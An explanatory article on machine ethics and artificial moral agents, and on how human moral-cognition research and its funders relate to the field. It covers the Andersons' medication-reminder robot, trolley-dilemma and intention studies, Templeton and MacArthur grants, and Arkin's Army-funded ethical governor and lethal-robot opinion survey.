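# Artificial Moral Agents and Human Moral Cognition as a Funded Research Area

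## Artificial moral agents and the study of human moral judgement

An artificial moral agent is a machine designed to recognise the morally relevant features of a situation and act accordingly. Machine ethics is the field that tries to build such machines and studies the questions they raise. Since about 2005, armies, science agencies, charitable foundations and AI companies have funded work in this field. Some have also funded research on moral cognition, the mental processes by which people make moral judgements and decisions. Psychologists and neuroscientists study these processes by experiment and observation. The two subjects are connected because a machine meant to respect human norms needs some source of information about them. These norms are shared expectations, varying with context, that an action is required, permitted or forbidden.

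When a competent adult in an assisted-living home refuses medication that a robot brings her, the robot can remind her again later, let the matter drop, or report the refusal to her doctor. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) described programming Nao, a small humanoid robot, to choose among these options. To their knowledge, it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to decide how to act. The stakes are usually low, but any nurse would treat a refused dose of insulin differently from a refused vitamin, and a timer cannot make that distinction.

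### How the field began

The phrase "machine ethics" is older than the field. In *A Question of Responsibility*, the science journalist Mitchell Waldrop (1987) began with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics and argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it. He suggested that people might need "a theory and practice of machine ethics". He also expected that having to explain right and wrong to a computer, which knows nothing about us, would make people re-examine their own ideas of both. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, credit Waldrop with the first use of the term. A timeline in Anderson and Anderson's article credits J. Storrs Hall in 2000, but Waldrop had used it thirteen years earlier.

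In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent". Allen, a philosopher of science and mind, had seen the question of how to make a machine behave ethically on a leading AI researcher's list of topics where philosophers could help. He recalled in a 2010 interview in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* that he was no ethicist, so he took the idea to Varner, a colleague who was. The three began with the technical question of whether a computer could work through an ethical theory such as Kant's or Bentham's at all.

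The paper also considered a way to tell whether a machine had succeeded, called the Moral Turing Test, which *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) set out again for engineers. It adapts Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether a questioner can tell its conversation from a person's. In the moral version, an interrogator reads pairs of descriptions, one of a person's action and one of a machine's, with every clue to identity removed. The machine fails if the interrogator picks it out more often than chance would allow. The test's inventors recognised that being indistinguishable from people may be too low a standard. A care robot that nagged patients as a tired nurse might, for example, could pass.

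In 2005 AAAI, the main American scholarly society for artificial intelligence, held a symposium on machine ethics that gave a scattered topic a research community. Allen and colleagues list some of the participants' contributions: a model that learned to weigh duties in cases of informed consent, an approach to mechanising deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), an artificial neural network that evaluated ethical decisions, and a tool for analysing rules through cases. A researcher whose paper was rejected complained, in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, that every paper on implementation except the neural network one relied on logic. That is probably an overstatement, since the proceedings also included a paper on what statistics could do for ethics, but the papers did lean towards logic. The field also included the study of people from the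 start. AAAI (2005) published one paper on how AI can help us understand moral cognition and another on modelling human moral faculties.

In their edited volume *Machine Ethics* (2011), Anderson and Anderson distinguish ethics for machines from ethics for the people who use them, based on who is responsible for behaving well. A hospital policy on when staff may switch on a care robot belongs to the older subject of ethics for users, while a procedure inside the robot for responding to a refusal belongs to machine ethics.

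### What the machine would have to be able to do

It is still disputed whether such a robot could ever be a moral agent in the same sense as its patient, and builders have mostly avoided the question. *Artificial morality* (2005), by Allen, Smit and Wallach, states the goal as designing agents that act as if they were moral agents, which leaves room for machines of widely varying sophistication.

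The best-known classification of machines as ethical agents comes from the philosopher James Moor. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) places the ethical impact agent at the lowest level. This is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, even a watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time.

An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, much as a cash machine has a daily withdrawal limit. A care robot of this type might be programmed never to dispense two doses within six hours and to alert the doctor after every missed dose. Its designers did the moral reasoning in advance, and the robot only follows the resulting rules.

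An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what it should do, and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. An explicit care robot would weigh the resident's refusal against her health, and would press harder over the insulin than over the vitamin even though nobody had written a separate instruction for either. Moor calls the next level up the full ethical agent, and his example is a normal adult human. The nurse makes the same judgements as the explicit robot and can often justify them, but she also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (her thoughts are about things in the world).

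Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit agents because full agents were too ambitious, "at least for now", and implicit ones too modest. He answered the objection that a robot without consciousness cannot do ethics by comparing ethics to chess. A chess program plays well if it receives the right information and processes it well, and nobody asks whether it is aware of the board. The analogy is limited because chess has rules that settle who won, while nothing comparable settles whether the robot was right to telephone the doctor.

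The distinction between implicit and explicit agents is also blurry. A robot might look up each drug in a table to set how long it waits before raising the alarm. One could call it an implicit agent with an elaborate reflex or an explicit agent with a crude grasp of harm. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) conceded that the difference may in some cases be only a matter of degree. This matters whenever a project announces an ethical robot, because much of the interest of the announcement depends on whether the robot is an implicit or explicit agent.

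Allen and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, used different terms for much the same contrast. Under operational morality, the designers make the moral decisions, which works while the machine has few options and fairly predictable surroundings. Functional morality requires the machine itself to have some capacity for moral assessment. Yale Scientific illustrated the distinction with the same example of a patient refusing medicine. Designers can foresee a refusal and program a response, but they can't foresee everything that a robot with more freedom of action will encounter. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are stricter than any of these writers, reserving the term artificial moral agent for robots that reason morally without real-time human input and about more than safety. This would exclude a robot that noticed the refusal and then asked a nurse what to do. Moor would have included that robot,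 and even a computer that only gives advice.

### Principles, cases, or both

One way to build an explicit agent is top-down design, in which builders program the machine with stated principles. A care robot might follow utilitarianism and add up the pleasure and displeasure that each option would bring to everyone affected, or it might follow a rule never to override a competent adult. Either way, its principles are known, and it can cite them when a relative asks why it acted as it did. But, as Allen says, it is hard to write rules specific enough to apply unambiguously in all circumstances. Principles also conflict. And a robot that must consider every consequence of a missed tablet will never finish, because the consequences continue without limit, from the patient's health to her daughter's worry and the doctor's schedule.

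Bottom-up design has the machine learn from cases, judgements or experience. The builders might collect records of refusals and what experienced nurses did each time, then let a learning algorithm find the pattern. Such a system can respond sensibly to a refusal unlike any in the records. The drawback is that people often cannot tell why a complex system produced a particular outcome, so a doctor who wants to know why the robot kept quiet may get no useful answer.

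Hybrid designs combine the two, and the program that Anderson and Anderson wrote for Nao can be read as one. They began with duties that medical ethics already recognises: to bring the patient the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect her autonomy. Each is a prima facie duty, which a person should normally honour but which another duty can outweigh. The Andersons used a learning algorithm to find the rule for deciding which duty takes priority. They gave it particular cases in which people had already determined the right decision, and it used inductive logic to abstract a principle from them. Under that principle, the robot should challenge the patient's refusal of the medicine whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare.

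The learning ended once the principle was finished. The Andersons coded it into the robot, and a doctor then supplied the facts for each medicine: when the patient should take it, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it and how long that harm would take to arrive, and the greatest good it could do and how long before that good was lost. From these figures the robot calculated how far each duty was satisfied or violated as time passed. It issued a reminder when the balance favoured reminding, and emailed the doctor only when the patient stood to suffer harm or lose considerable benefit. The robot therefore treated the insulin and the vitamin differently because of the figures the doctor had supplied.

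Allen imagined a more ambitious hybrid that would keep learning. A trained layer would give the robot good immediate reactions, and a second process would later check the outcomes against principles. If the robot later learned that its reminders had humiliated the resident in front of her visitors, it would retrain its reactions or revise its principles. Allen admitted that this part of the project may be science fiction.

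### How people judge and how they ought to judge

Nao learned its principle from cases with human verdicts attached, and the design depends on those verdicts being right. Research on moral cognition produces descriptive claims, which state how people judge, but a robot that acts needs a normative claim about how people ought to judge, even if its builders never write it down. If a survey found that four in five nurses would leave a refused sleeping pill on the bedside table and say no more about it, that descriptive finding would not show that leaving the pill is right, because the fifth nurse may have better reasons.

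Some early proposals moved quickly from what people judge acceptable to what a machine should do. Anderson and Anderson mention a 2005 scheme by Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University, who wanted to search the web for what people had considered acceptable and use the statistics to answer new questions. A robot built this way would always treat the majority view as correct. The Andersons proposed staying in narrow domains where most ethicists agree, and not letting machines decide on their own where ethicists disagree. This is safer, but it still relies on people's opinions, in this case those of ethicists rather than the public.

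A builder may still need to consider psychology. Allen and colleagues addressed the objection that doing so confuses the ethics people have with the ethics they should have. They replied that excluding psychology means taking a premature stand on open questions, such as whether normal moral development depends on acquiring the right emotional reactions. If it does, a builder who ignores emotion has left out part of moral competence. The reply seems sound, but it shows only that facts about people can bear on how to build the machine. It gives no way to derive the right answer about the sleeping pill from a count of nurses.

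### Three uses of findings about people

A machine builder can use a finding about human moral judgement as a design to copy, as a set of judgements to predict, or as evidence of what users expect from a machine. Funders and researchers often speak of human moral cognition "informing" a robot without specifying which use they mean, though each use requires a different kind of evidence.

To copy human moral judgement, a builder needs to know how people arrive at it. Allen argued that moral agents never have time to compute all the consequences of an act, so people rely on trained dispositions to react acceptably. Reflection, pride, regret and shame then strengthen or weaken those dispositions. A care robot built on that model would have quick habits for responding to refusals and a slower process that corrects those habits. Allen and colleagues thought copying child development might be the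 most practicable route, although they noted that the process works unreliably on children. A builder who copies people may also copy their faults. Anderson and Anderson pointed out that emotion often leads people to behave badly and that people favour themselves and those close to them.

Predicting moral judgements requires less scientific understanding, because the builder needs to know only what people conclude in a range of cases, and the machine may reach the same conclusions by any method. Marcello Guarini of the University of Windsor suggested in 2006 that one could train a neural network on existing cases until it identified the acceptable decision in similar ones. Success is then easy to measure by comparing the robot's response to each refusal with what a panel of nurses would have done. But the measurement is only as reliable as the panel, and panels disagree. Moor therefore preferred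 to ask a robot for its justifications and judge those.

Users' expectations are a separate matter, because people may hold a robot to different standards than a nurse. A resident might accept persistent reminders from a nurse she likes and resent the same words from a machine. Moor argued that even if a robot were perfectly competent to decide what someone should eat next, she would still be justified in wanting to decide for herself. Expectations can also be mistaken. Allen worried about Kismet and Nexi, two robots from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that display emotions, because a person who sees a robot look sad in response to her own sad face may assume it has more empathy than it does. He also thought that a robot needs to detect people's emotional reactions, since a resident's anger is a sign that it should reconsider what it just did. Evidence about how people respond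 to robots has to come from studies of people dealing with machines, or at least imagining them, rather than from experiments on how people judge one another.

### How a question becomes a grant

In a public agency, the funding process usually starts with a programme officer, the official who defines a research topic and invites proposals. The officer publishes a call for proposals, which describes the problem, explains why it matters to the agency, and sets the budget and deadline. Teams from universities or companies submit plans of work, reviewers score them, and the officer recommends which to fund. The agency then awards grants, which typically last a few years and require regular reports. Programme officers have considerable influence in a field this small, and one who finds the care robot's dilemma interesting can start a new line of research.

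Basic research grants fund work to improve understanding, without a particular product in view, and the researchers normally publish what they find. In procurement, a buyer orders goods or services to a specification. For example, an agency funds basic research when it pays psychologists to study how patients react to an insistent robot, while a health service that orders two hundred robots with a working refusal procedure is procuring. Applied research and prototype development lie in between. Military funders do all of these things, so an army or navy grant to study robot ethics is weak evidence that the funder intends to field an ethical robot. Allen said in 2010 that the US Army and the US Navy had both funded projects on ethical behaviour in robots. He acknowledged the cynical view that the services wanted cover for more impersonal ways of killing, but thought it underestimated how many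 officers have deep moral concerns about modern warfare.

Private foundations and companies have more freedom in choosing whom to fund. Some publish calls much as agencies do, while others invite applicants they already know and explain the choice in a paragraph or not at all.

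## Private foundations and the laboratory study of moral judgement

Most of the foundations that paid for early experiments on moral judgement were interested in law, virtue or the brain, not machines. The experiments also departed somewhat from earlier psychology, in which Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had studied morality largely by asking people, often children, to explain their verdicts. After 2000, a younger group of researchers began to vary the details of a story and measure how people's verdicts, and sometimes their brain activity, changed.

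### Trolleys in a brain scanner

Most people think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Most also think it wrong to push a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path, although this too would kill one person to save five. Philosophers had proposed many principles to explain both verdicts, but each ran into counterexamples. Joshua Greene, then a graduate student in philosophy at Princeton, looked for a psychological explanation. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a stronger emotional reaction than the thought of hitting a switch, and that this reaction changes people's verdict.

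They used 60 short dilemmas, some with no moral content, such as whether to travel by bus or by train. Two coders sorted the moral dilemmas into personal and impersonal ones. A dilemma counted as personal if the proposed act could be expected to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. Pushing the stranger and stealing one person's organs to save five others were therefore personal, while diverting the trolley and keeping the money from a lost wallet were impersonal. Nine undergraduates read the dilemmas inside a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, and pressed a button to call each act appropriate or inappropriate. A second group of nine then completed a slightly revised version.

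In both groups, personal dilemmas produced more activity than the others in three areas that earlier imaging studies had linked to emotion. Some areas linked to working memory were less active. The researchers also timed the second group's answers. Participants took longer to approve of a personal violation than to reject one, as if they first had to overcome a reaction against it. The other dilemmas showed no such difference. To test whether people were simply slow to give unpopular answers, the researchers had included dilemmas in which most participants approved of the violation. Approval was also slow in these dilemmas, including one in which a parent smothers a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding and killing a whole group.

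The sample of eighteen undergraduates was small, and an area that is active during emotion may also be active during other kinds of thought. One of Greene's three areas, the angular gyrus, borders a region that later researchers tied to thinking about other people's beliefs. In a follow-up with five participants, reading emotional words did not significantly activate the three areas. Greene and colleagues concluded that the dilemmas had done more than expose people to upsetting language, but the same result makes it less certain that activity in those areas is a sign of emotion. Greene and colleagues also called the division between personal and impersonal dilemmas a "first cut" and their conclusion purely descriptive.

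### The dual-process account and its critics

These results became part of a larger theory in which two kinds of process compete. Automatic emotional reactions tend to produce deontological judgements, which forbid certain acts whatever good they would do, while slower, controlled reasoning tends to produce utilitarian judgements, which favour the best overall outcome. Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004) supported this dual-process account with more scans in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*. Areas associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control were engaged when people resolved hard personal dilemmas in which the utilitarian answer required a personal violation. In 2008 Greene's group reported that cognitive load, meaning a second task that occupies the mind, interfered selectively with utilitarian judgements, as one would expect if those judgements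 need effort.

Greene has answered so many of his critics that the publication list in his curriculum vitae (2023) also serves as a guide to them. McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and Mackenzie reanalysed the 2001 reaction times and argued that the difference came from a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone quickly rejected the act. Greene accepted this in his 2009 reply, so the reaction times are no longer good evidence for the theory. He maintained that other evidence still supported it.

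Kahane and colleagues raised a deeper problem in 2012 when they argued that deontological judgements are sometimes the counter-intuitive ones. Someone who refuses on principle to tell a kind lie is following a rule against her first reaction, whereas on the dual-process account the rule should come from that reaction. Greene and two co-authors replied with new data and questioned whether such judgements are counter-intuitive. Other critics have asked whether people who approve of sacrificing one for five care about the greater good, and whether answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict what people do when the choice is real. Greene was still replying to objections in 2023. One was that people often make compromise judgements that satisfy neither side fully, and he answered that he had never denied this in his theory.

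It seems fairly well established that automatic reactions and controlled reasoning both contribute to moral judgement and sometimes conflict. The pairing of emotion with deontological judgement and reasoning with utilitarian judgement is much more open to dispute. A builder who copied the account would give a robot a fast alarm against certain acts and a slower calculation of outcomes, rather like the hybrid Allen imagined, but would have no basis in the theory for deciding which should override the other.

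### Haidt and the reasons people give

In the same year as the trolley study, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt published "The emotional dog and its rational tail". He argued that moral judgement is mostly rapid, automatic and unconscious intuition, and that the reasoning people offer usually comes afterwards. He called this account "social intuitionist" partly because he expected people's reasoning to change other people's intuitions more than their own. According to Cushman, Young and Greene in "Our multi-system moral psychology" (2010), a central motivation for this view is that people often cannot give a rational basis for their strong moral convictions.

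Cushman and Greene (2011) point out that people's justifications are sometimes more considered than the early studies suggested. People who condemn incest, for example, tend to appeal to possible harm to a child, the family or the siblings themselves. People also reason explicitly in utilitarian terms and often invoke principles about causing and intending harm. Greene had hoped from the beginning to find a middle ground between the older rationalism and the newer emphasis on emotion, and on this point his view has held up better than the more extreme readings of Haidt's.

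The dispute matters to anyone who collects human judgements for a machine. If Haidt is broadly right, when a nurse accepts a patient's refusal to take a tablet, her explanation may be a poor guide to why she did so, and a developer would do better to record what she did. Moor's proposal to assess a robot by the justifications it gives would then also hold the robot to a standard that the people it is modelled on often fail to meet.

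### Intention and outcome

Other experiments examined how people weigh intentions against outcomes. In one scenario, Grace puts white powder in a co-worker's coffee. In one version she thinks the powder is poison, but it is sugar and the co-worker is fine. In another she thinks it is sugar because the container is mislabelled, but it is poison and the co-worker dies. Young and Waytz (2013) report that participants almost universally judge the failed poisoning morally worse than the accidental one. Tsoi and Young (2018) explain that young children judge more by outcome, and become more lenient towards accidents only once they can take account of another person's beliefs.

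Fiery Cushman, then at Harvard, measured how much each factor contributes. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) opens with two drunk drivers who lose control on the same icy roads. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts, while the other kills a girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison. They seem to have behaved equally badly, but few people would want to give them the same sentence.

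For the experiment, Cushman wrote eight basic stories and varied three facts in each. In one, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn his hand, whether she believes the heat will reach it, and whether he gets burned or lets go in time. That gives eight versions of each story and 64 in all. Volunteers on a public website each read eight of them. One group of 160 rated how wrong the behaviour was, and another group of 160 rated how much blame the person deserved. Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in the average ratings came from each fact.

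| | How wrong was it? | How much blame? |
|---|---|---|
| What the person believed would happen | 62% | 50% |
| What the person wanted to happen | 21% | 13% |
| What actually happened | 3% | 22% |

The rest came from interactions and error. Outcomes hardly affected judgements of wrongness but accounted for over a fifth of the variation in blame, and a second experiment found a similar contrast between permissibility and punishment. Belief also affected judgements more than desire did. Participants thought it worse for Jenny to weld while expecting a burn she did not want than while hoping for a burn she did not expect. These percentages come from stories that state everyone's beliefs outright, and they would probably change if participants had to guess what Jenny was thinking.

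Cushman proposed that people run two separate processes, one that starts from a harm and looks for whoever caused it, and another that starts from an action and examines the actor's mental state. His best evidence was an odd result about failed attempts. Suppose Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails, but a stray spark from someone else's torch burns him anyway. People punish an attempt like hers less than they would if he had escaped unhurt. If people added up intention and causation, the spark should make no difference to Jenny's punishment. Cushman argued that the injury prompts people to look for its cause, which distracts them from what Jenny was trying to do. He acknowledged that the most specific version of this result came from a single pair of stories.

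Brain research has added evidence about the mental-state process. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, Young and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses to interfere with a region behind and above the right ear. Participants judged attempted harms as less forbidden than when the pulses targeted another site. Because the experimenters intervened on the region, the finding is better evidence of cause and effect than a scan alone would be.

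Dungan and Young (2019), in *Asking 'why?' enhances theory of mind when evaluating harm*, note that whether someone acted on purpose affects judgements of assault more than judgements of "purity" violations such as incest. Judgements of outcome and intention can also influence each other. In a recent review, *Mental states*, Kupfer and colleagues (2026) uphold Cushman's finding about wrongness, but add that people may infer a bad intention from a bad result.

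The wording of questions matters to machine builders, because a team that asks a panel how wrong a robot's action was, then uses the answers to predict whom people will blame, will underestimate the effect of bad luck. Bertram Malle's account of blame, which the US Navy later supported along with other moral psychology, also treats blame as distinct from wrongness.

### Who paid

Public and private money both supported this research from the start. Greene and colleagues thanked the Pew Charitable Trusts and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency for basic research, for supporting the 2001 study. They gave grant numbers but did not state the amounts or what either funder had hoped to learn. Greene also held fellowships, including one from the National Institutes of Health, the federal medical research agency, between 2003 and 2006. Liane Young, a psychologist who worked with Cushman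 on several of the intention experiments, held an NSF graduate fellowship from 2006 to 2008. During that time she published *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment* (2007) with Cushman and colleagues.

In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman thanks colleagues, editors and reviewers but no funder. The study used website volunteers, so it may not have needed much money. Paddock reports in Medical News Today that the magnetic stimulation experiment had support from the National Center for Research Resources, which was part of the National Institutes of Health, as well as two research institutes and the Simons and Packard foundations.

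The largest single commitment came from the MacArthur Foundation, which in October 2007 announced $10 million over three years for a Law and Neuroscience Project based at the University of California, Santa Barbara. According to the announcement, reproduced by UC Santa Barbara (2007), the project aimed to help bring neuroscience into the US legal system and to consider how courts should deal with new brain-scanning techniques. Jonathan Fanton, the foundation's president, thought the effect on the law could be "as dramatic as DNA testing". The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga directed the project with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, and participants came from more than two dozen universities, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New $10 Million MacArthur Project Integrates Law and Neuroscience*.

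In 2010 the foundation gave Vanderbilt University a further $700,000 to work out topics for a second phase (Vanderbilt University, 2010). It then committed $4.8 million to a Vanderbilt-led study of criminal behaviour and the use of brain evidence in court, according to WPLN's *Vanderbilt to Lead MacArthur Law and Neuroscience Study*. The three awards total $15.5 million, but not all of that should be counted as money for the study of moral judgement, and MacArthur published only network totals, without a breakdown by experiment. Greene's own list includes $5,750 from the project in 2010–2011 for work on free will and responsibility, and a joint award to study dishonesty in psychopaths. Research on criminal law and research on moral judgement overlap, since criminal courts have to judge intent. Young and colleagues opened their 2007 paper by asking whether the basis of criminality is causing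 harm or believing that one will.

The John Templeton Foundation came much closer to funding moral psychology for its own sake. The investor John Templeton founded it in 1987, and it supports research on what it calls "Big Questions". Young, who moved to Boston College in 2011, lists her external grants in her curriculum vitae (2023).

| Years | Funder | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2014 | John Templeton Foundation | $249,696 | When, why and how people behave better |
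| 2011–2015 | Dana Foundation | $300,000 | Social and moral cognition in autism |
| 2012–2016 | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | $50,000 | Psychology and neuroscience of moral behaviour |
| 2014–2016 | Templeton Science of Prospection Award | $145,000 | Imagining events as a way to encourage helping |
| 2014–2017 | John Templeton Foundation | $261,130 | How people conceive of God's mind |
| 2016–2020 | NSF | $382,643 | Social cognition in competition and cooperation |
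| 2018–2022 | John Templeton Foundation | $2,743,961 | Reasoning in moral thought and action |
| 2022–2024 | John Templeton Foundation | $2,834,962 | Social norms and virtue |

The foundation's four direct grants total about $6.1 million, roughly sixteen times the NSF award. One laboratory cannot represent the field, and the list leaves out fellowships that Young's students won from public agencies. Still, by the late 2010s a private foundation was by far the largest funder of one of the field's best-known laboratories.

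Cushman was Young's co-investigator on the reasoning grant. The Heights, Boston College's student newspaper, reported that it was the largest of three grants the foundation made to the college's professors that year. A project description published by the John Templeton Foundation appears to be for this grant. In it, the applicants accept that emotion and circumstance often affect moral behaviour, but call the view that morality is rarely rational "unmotivated". They set out to test the hypothesis that reason plays a pervasive and essential part in moral learning and action, and hoped to move psychologists, policymakers and the public towards a more balanced view of reason.

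This hypothesis might well appeal to a funder interested in virtue, and it runs against the strong version of Haidt's account. The grant was therefore more than neutral support for whatever psychologists happened to be studying, though that does not make the results suspect. The foundation had also published a less flattering view. In 2011, Greene answered "less than it should" in an essay for its Big Questions series on whether moral action depends on reasoning.

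### Machines as aids to human morality

Templeton World Charity Foundation, a separate charity that also carries John Templeton's name, addressed artificial intelligence directly in a call for proposals, *Morality in the Machine Age*. The call's stated goal is to develop AI tools that strengthen people's moral capacities and promote "human spiritual betterment"; the foundation did not set out to make machines moral. It was worried that people would hand moral decisions to software and then lose the habit of making them. One of its examples was using algorithms to predict which criminals are likely to offend again.

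The foundation justified its spending by arguing that companies already pay heavily for profitable AI, while little direct funding goes to AI's effects on human agency and moral development. It therefore planned to co-fund many of the projects, adding money for moral questions to technical work that others already supported. Suggested tasks included surveying how AI magnifies or diminishes moral capacities, making it possible to understand how AI systems work internally, and connecting AI researchers with faith traditions. Applicants could also propose tools that alert users to moral problems they might have missed.

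The foundation would not fund fully autonomous machine intelligences, or technologies meant to replace human moral decision-making with a machine's. The Andersons' robot, which worked out for itself when to email the doctor, would have been a doubtful candidate, while a robot that left the decision to a nurse would have fitted well. The boundary was not entirely clear, however, because the suggested tasks also included finding ways to make machines act in keeping with human moral decisions, and to give them general capacities for handling complex situations that raise moral issues. A team could pursue either of these tasks and end up with something close to an artificial moral agent.

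The foundation favoured systems that regularly question their users and invite them to opt in or audit a decision, so that people do not become "morally flaccid". It cited no evidence that this works. A nurse who has to confirm forty robot suggestions in a shift may soon confirm them all without thinking. The foundation acknowledged that strengthening someone's morality is hard to define, because different schools of ethics can recommend opposite actions. It described the choice between them as a philosophical question, not a scientific one. It also observed that the study of ethics often reduces complicated situations to simplified scenarios, a description that fits the trolley dilemmas.

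The Templeton World Charity Foundation awarded $233,680 to Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, for the project *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, from July 2021 to June 2024. Lazar asked whether "moral automation", the use of AI to make decisions with moral implications, would reduce people's skill at moral judgement. His team planned to combine philosophy, social psychology and computer science to identify the kinds of moral automation that exist or are likely, determine how worried people should be, and then propose technical and institutional remedies. Lazar also expected some gains, because automation might free people for the morally demanding parts of their personal relationships, and AI research might make new kinds of moral knowledge possible.

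The grant's results are harder to establish. The foundation promised scholarship "of the highest order" and wider efforts to put the research to use, but its record of the grant lists no papers, tools or findings. Without such a list, it would be difficult to attribute results to this award, because Lazar had other funding and his university's larger programme on humane machine intelligence was a partner in the project.

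People get worse at tasks they automate. The argument that they will lose moral skill in this way depends on moral judgement resembling those tasks, and it may not. Pilots who rarely land by hand get no practice at landing elsewhere, but people make moral judgements all day, at home as well as at work. The worry is more plausible for specialised judgement. For example, if a robot dealt with every patient who refused a tablet, new nurses might never learn to tell a frightened patient from a stubborn one.

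Such a loss would also be hard to measure. A researcher could give Cushman's stories to nurses before and after a year of relying on the robot, and see whether they gave less weight to intention the second time. That would detect a change in how they judge, but the researcher would still need an argument that the change was for the worse.

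## The US Army and the ethical governor, 2006–2009

In 2006 the Army Research Office, which funds basic research for the US Army, began funding work on software that could decide, without asking a person each time, whether a robot may kill. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's rules would have excluded the project. The office gave Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. Arkin planned to survey opinion in the first year, design the system in the second, and build and test a prototype in the third.

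### Why the Army paid

Arkin called the project "a hard sell". He had raised robot ethics at a meeting about the Army's future research that focused on its heavy investment in robots, and was surprised that nobody ridiculed the idea. The grant was far smaller than any he had previously received from the Defense Department, and he thought this might reflect the department's lack of enthusiasm for the subject. The amount was about a ninth of what the John Templeton Foundation later gave Liane Young's laboratory for its project on moral reasoning.

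In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin gave three reasons for the work. Robots might act more humanely than people do under the stress of combat. The software could warn commanders about the ethical consequences of using such robots. Engineers could also build accountability into the machines from the start, rather than leaving investigators to assign blame afterwards. The report carries the standard notice that its views are not official Army policy, so these are Arkin's reasons, and the Army's may have been narrower. In 2014 slides titled *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, he listed the military's motives for using robots as needing fewer soldiers, fighting over larger areas, striking farther and losing fewer of its own people, and noted that reducing ethical violations was not yet among them.

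The cover sheet of the final report dates the project from 1 July to 30 November 2006, but the text describes a three-year project. The text is almost certainly right, because the survey closed in October 2007 and the technical reports on the prototype date from 2009.

Arkin's first reason depends on how badly soldiers behave. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a survey of American troops in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office. About one in ten soldiers and Marines reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. The survey came out in November 2006, four months after the grant began, so it strengthened Arkin's case but cannot have prompted the award.

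Arkin expected robots to behave more ethically than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure what it is looking at. Its designers can leave out anger and fear. It might also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thought this was one reason the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also hoped that robots working beside soldiers would report any abuses they observed, and that their presence alone might deter some.

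The argument compares actual soldiers with hypothetical future robots. The Iraq survey also provides evidence mainly of hostility and deliberate misconduct. A robot without anger would presumably not kick a prisoner, but it might mistake a farmer for a gunman far more often than a soldier would, and the survey provides no basis for estimating how often.

### What people thought of lethal robots

Arkin ran the opinion survey with Lilia Moshkina, one of his graduate students, and they reported it in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007). They asked about a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including whether to use lethal force. They recruited through robotics conferences and newsletters, online discussion groups, and press articles in The Economist and elsewhere. Most participants had to request a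 link to the questionnaire. The researchers also emailed 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 replied. In total, 517 people responded, and 430 of them answered enough questions to be counted.

The sample was far from representative of the public. Fifty-four per cent had worked in robotics research, 30% had military experience and 16% had made policy, with some overlap, while 27% had none of these backgrounds. Eighty-nine per cent were men, and 86% had a positive attitude towards robots. Of those who quit partway, the largest group stopped at the questions about which uses of soldiers and robots were acceptable. Moshkina and Arkin suspected that the subject made them uncomfortable. If so, the people who remained were probably more at ease with lethal robots than those who quit. The researchers treated most of the results as descriptive and ran statistical tests only on the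 roboticists.

| Share who found its use acceptable | Averaged over military roles | Averaged over situations that involve taking life |
|---|---|---|
| Human soldier | 85% | 68% |
| Robot under a soldier's control | 73% | 56% |
| Autonomous robot | 51% | 33% |

Support fell as human control decreased, most sharply between the controlled robot and the autonomous one. Arkin's summary for the Army emphasised that 56% of participants rejected letting an autonomous robot take human life. But when the questions named roles and did not mention killing, a bare majority accepted autonomous robots. Acceptance varied widely by role, with 85% accepting an autonomous robot for reconnaissance and only 30% for crowd control.

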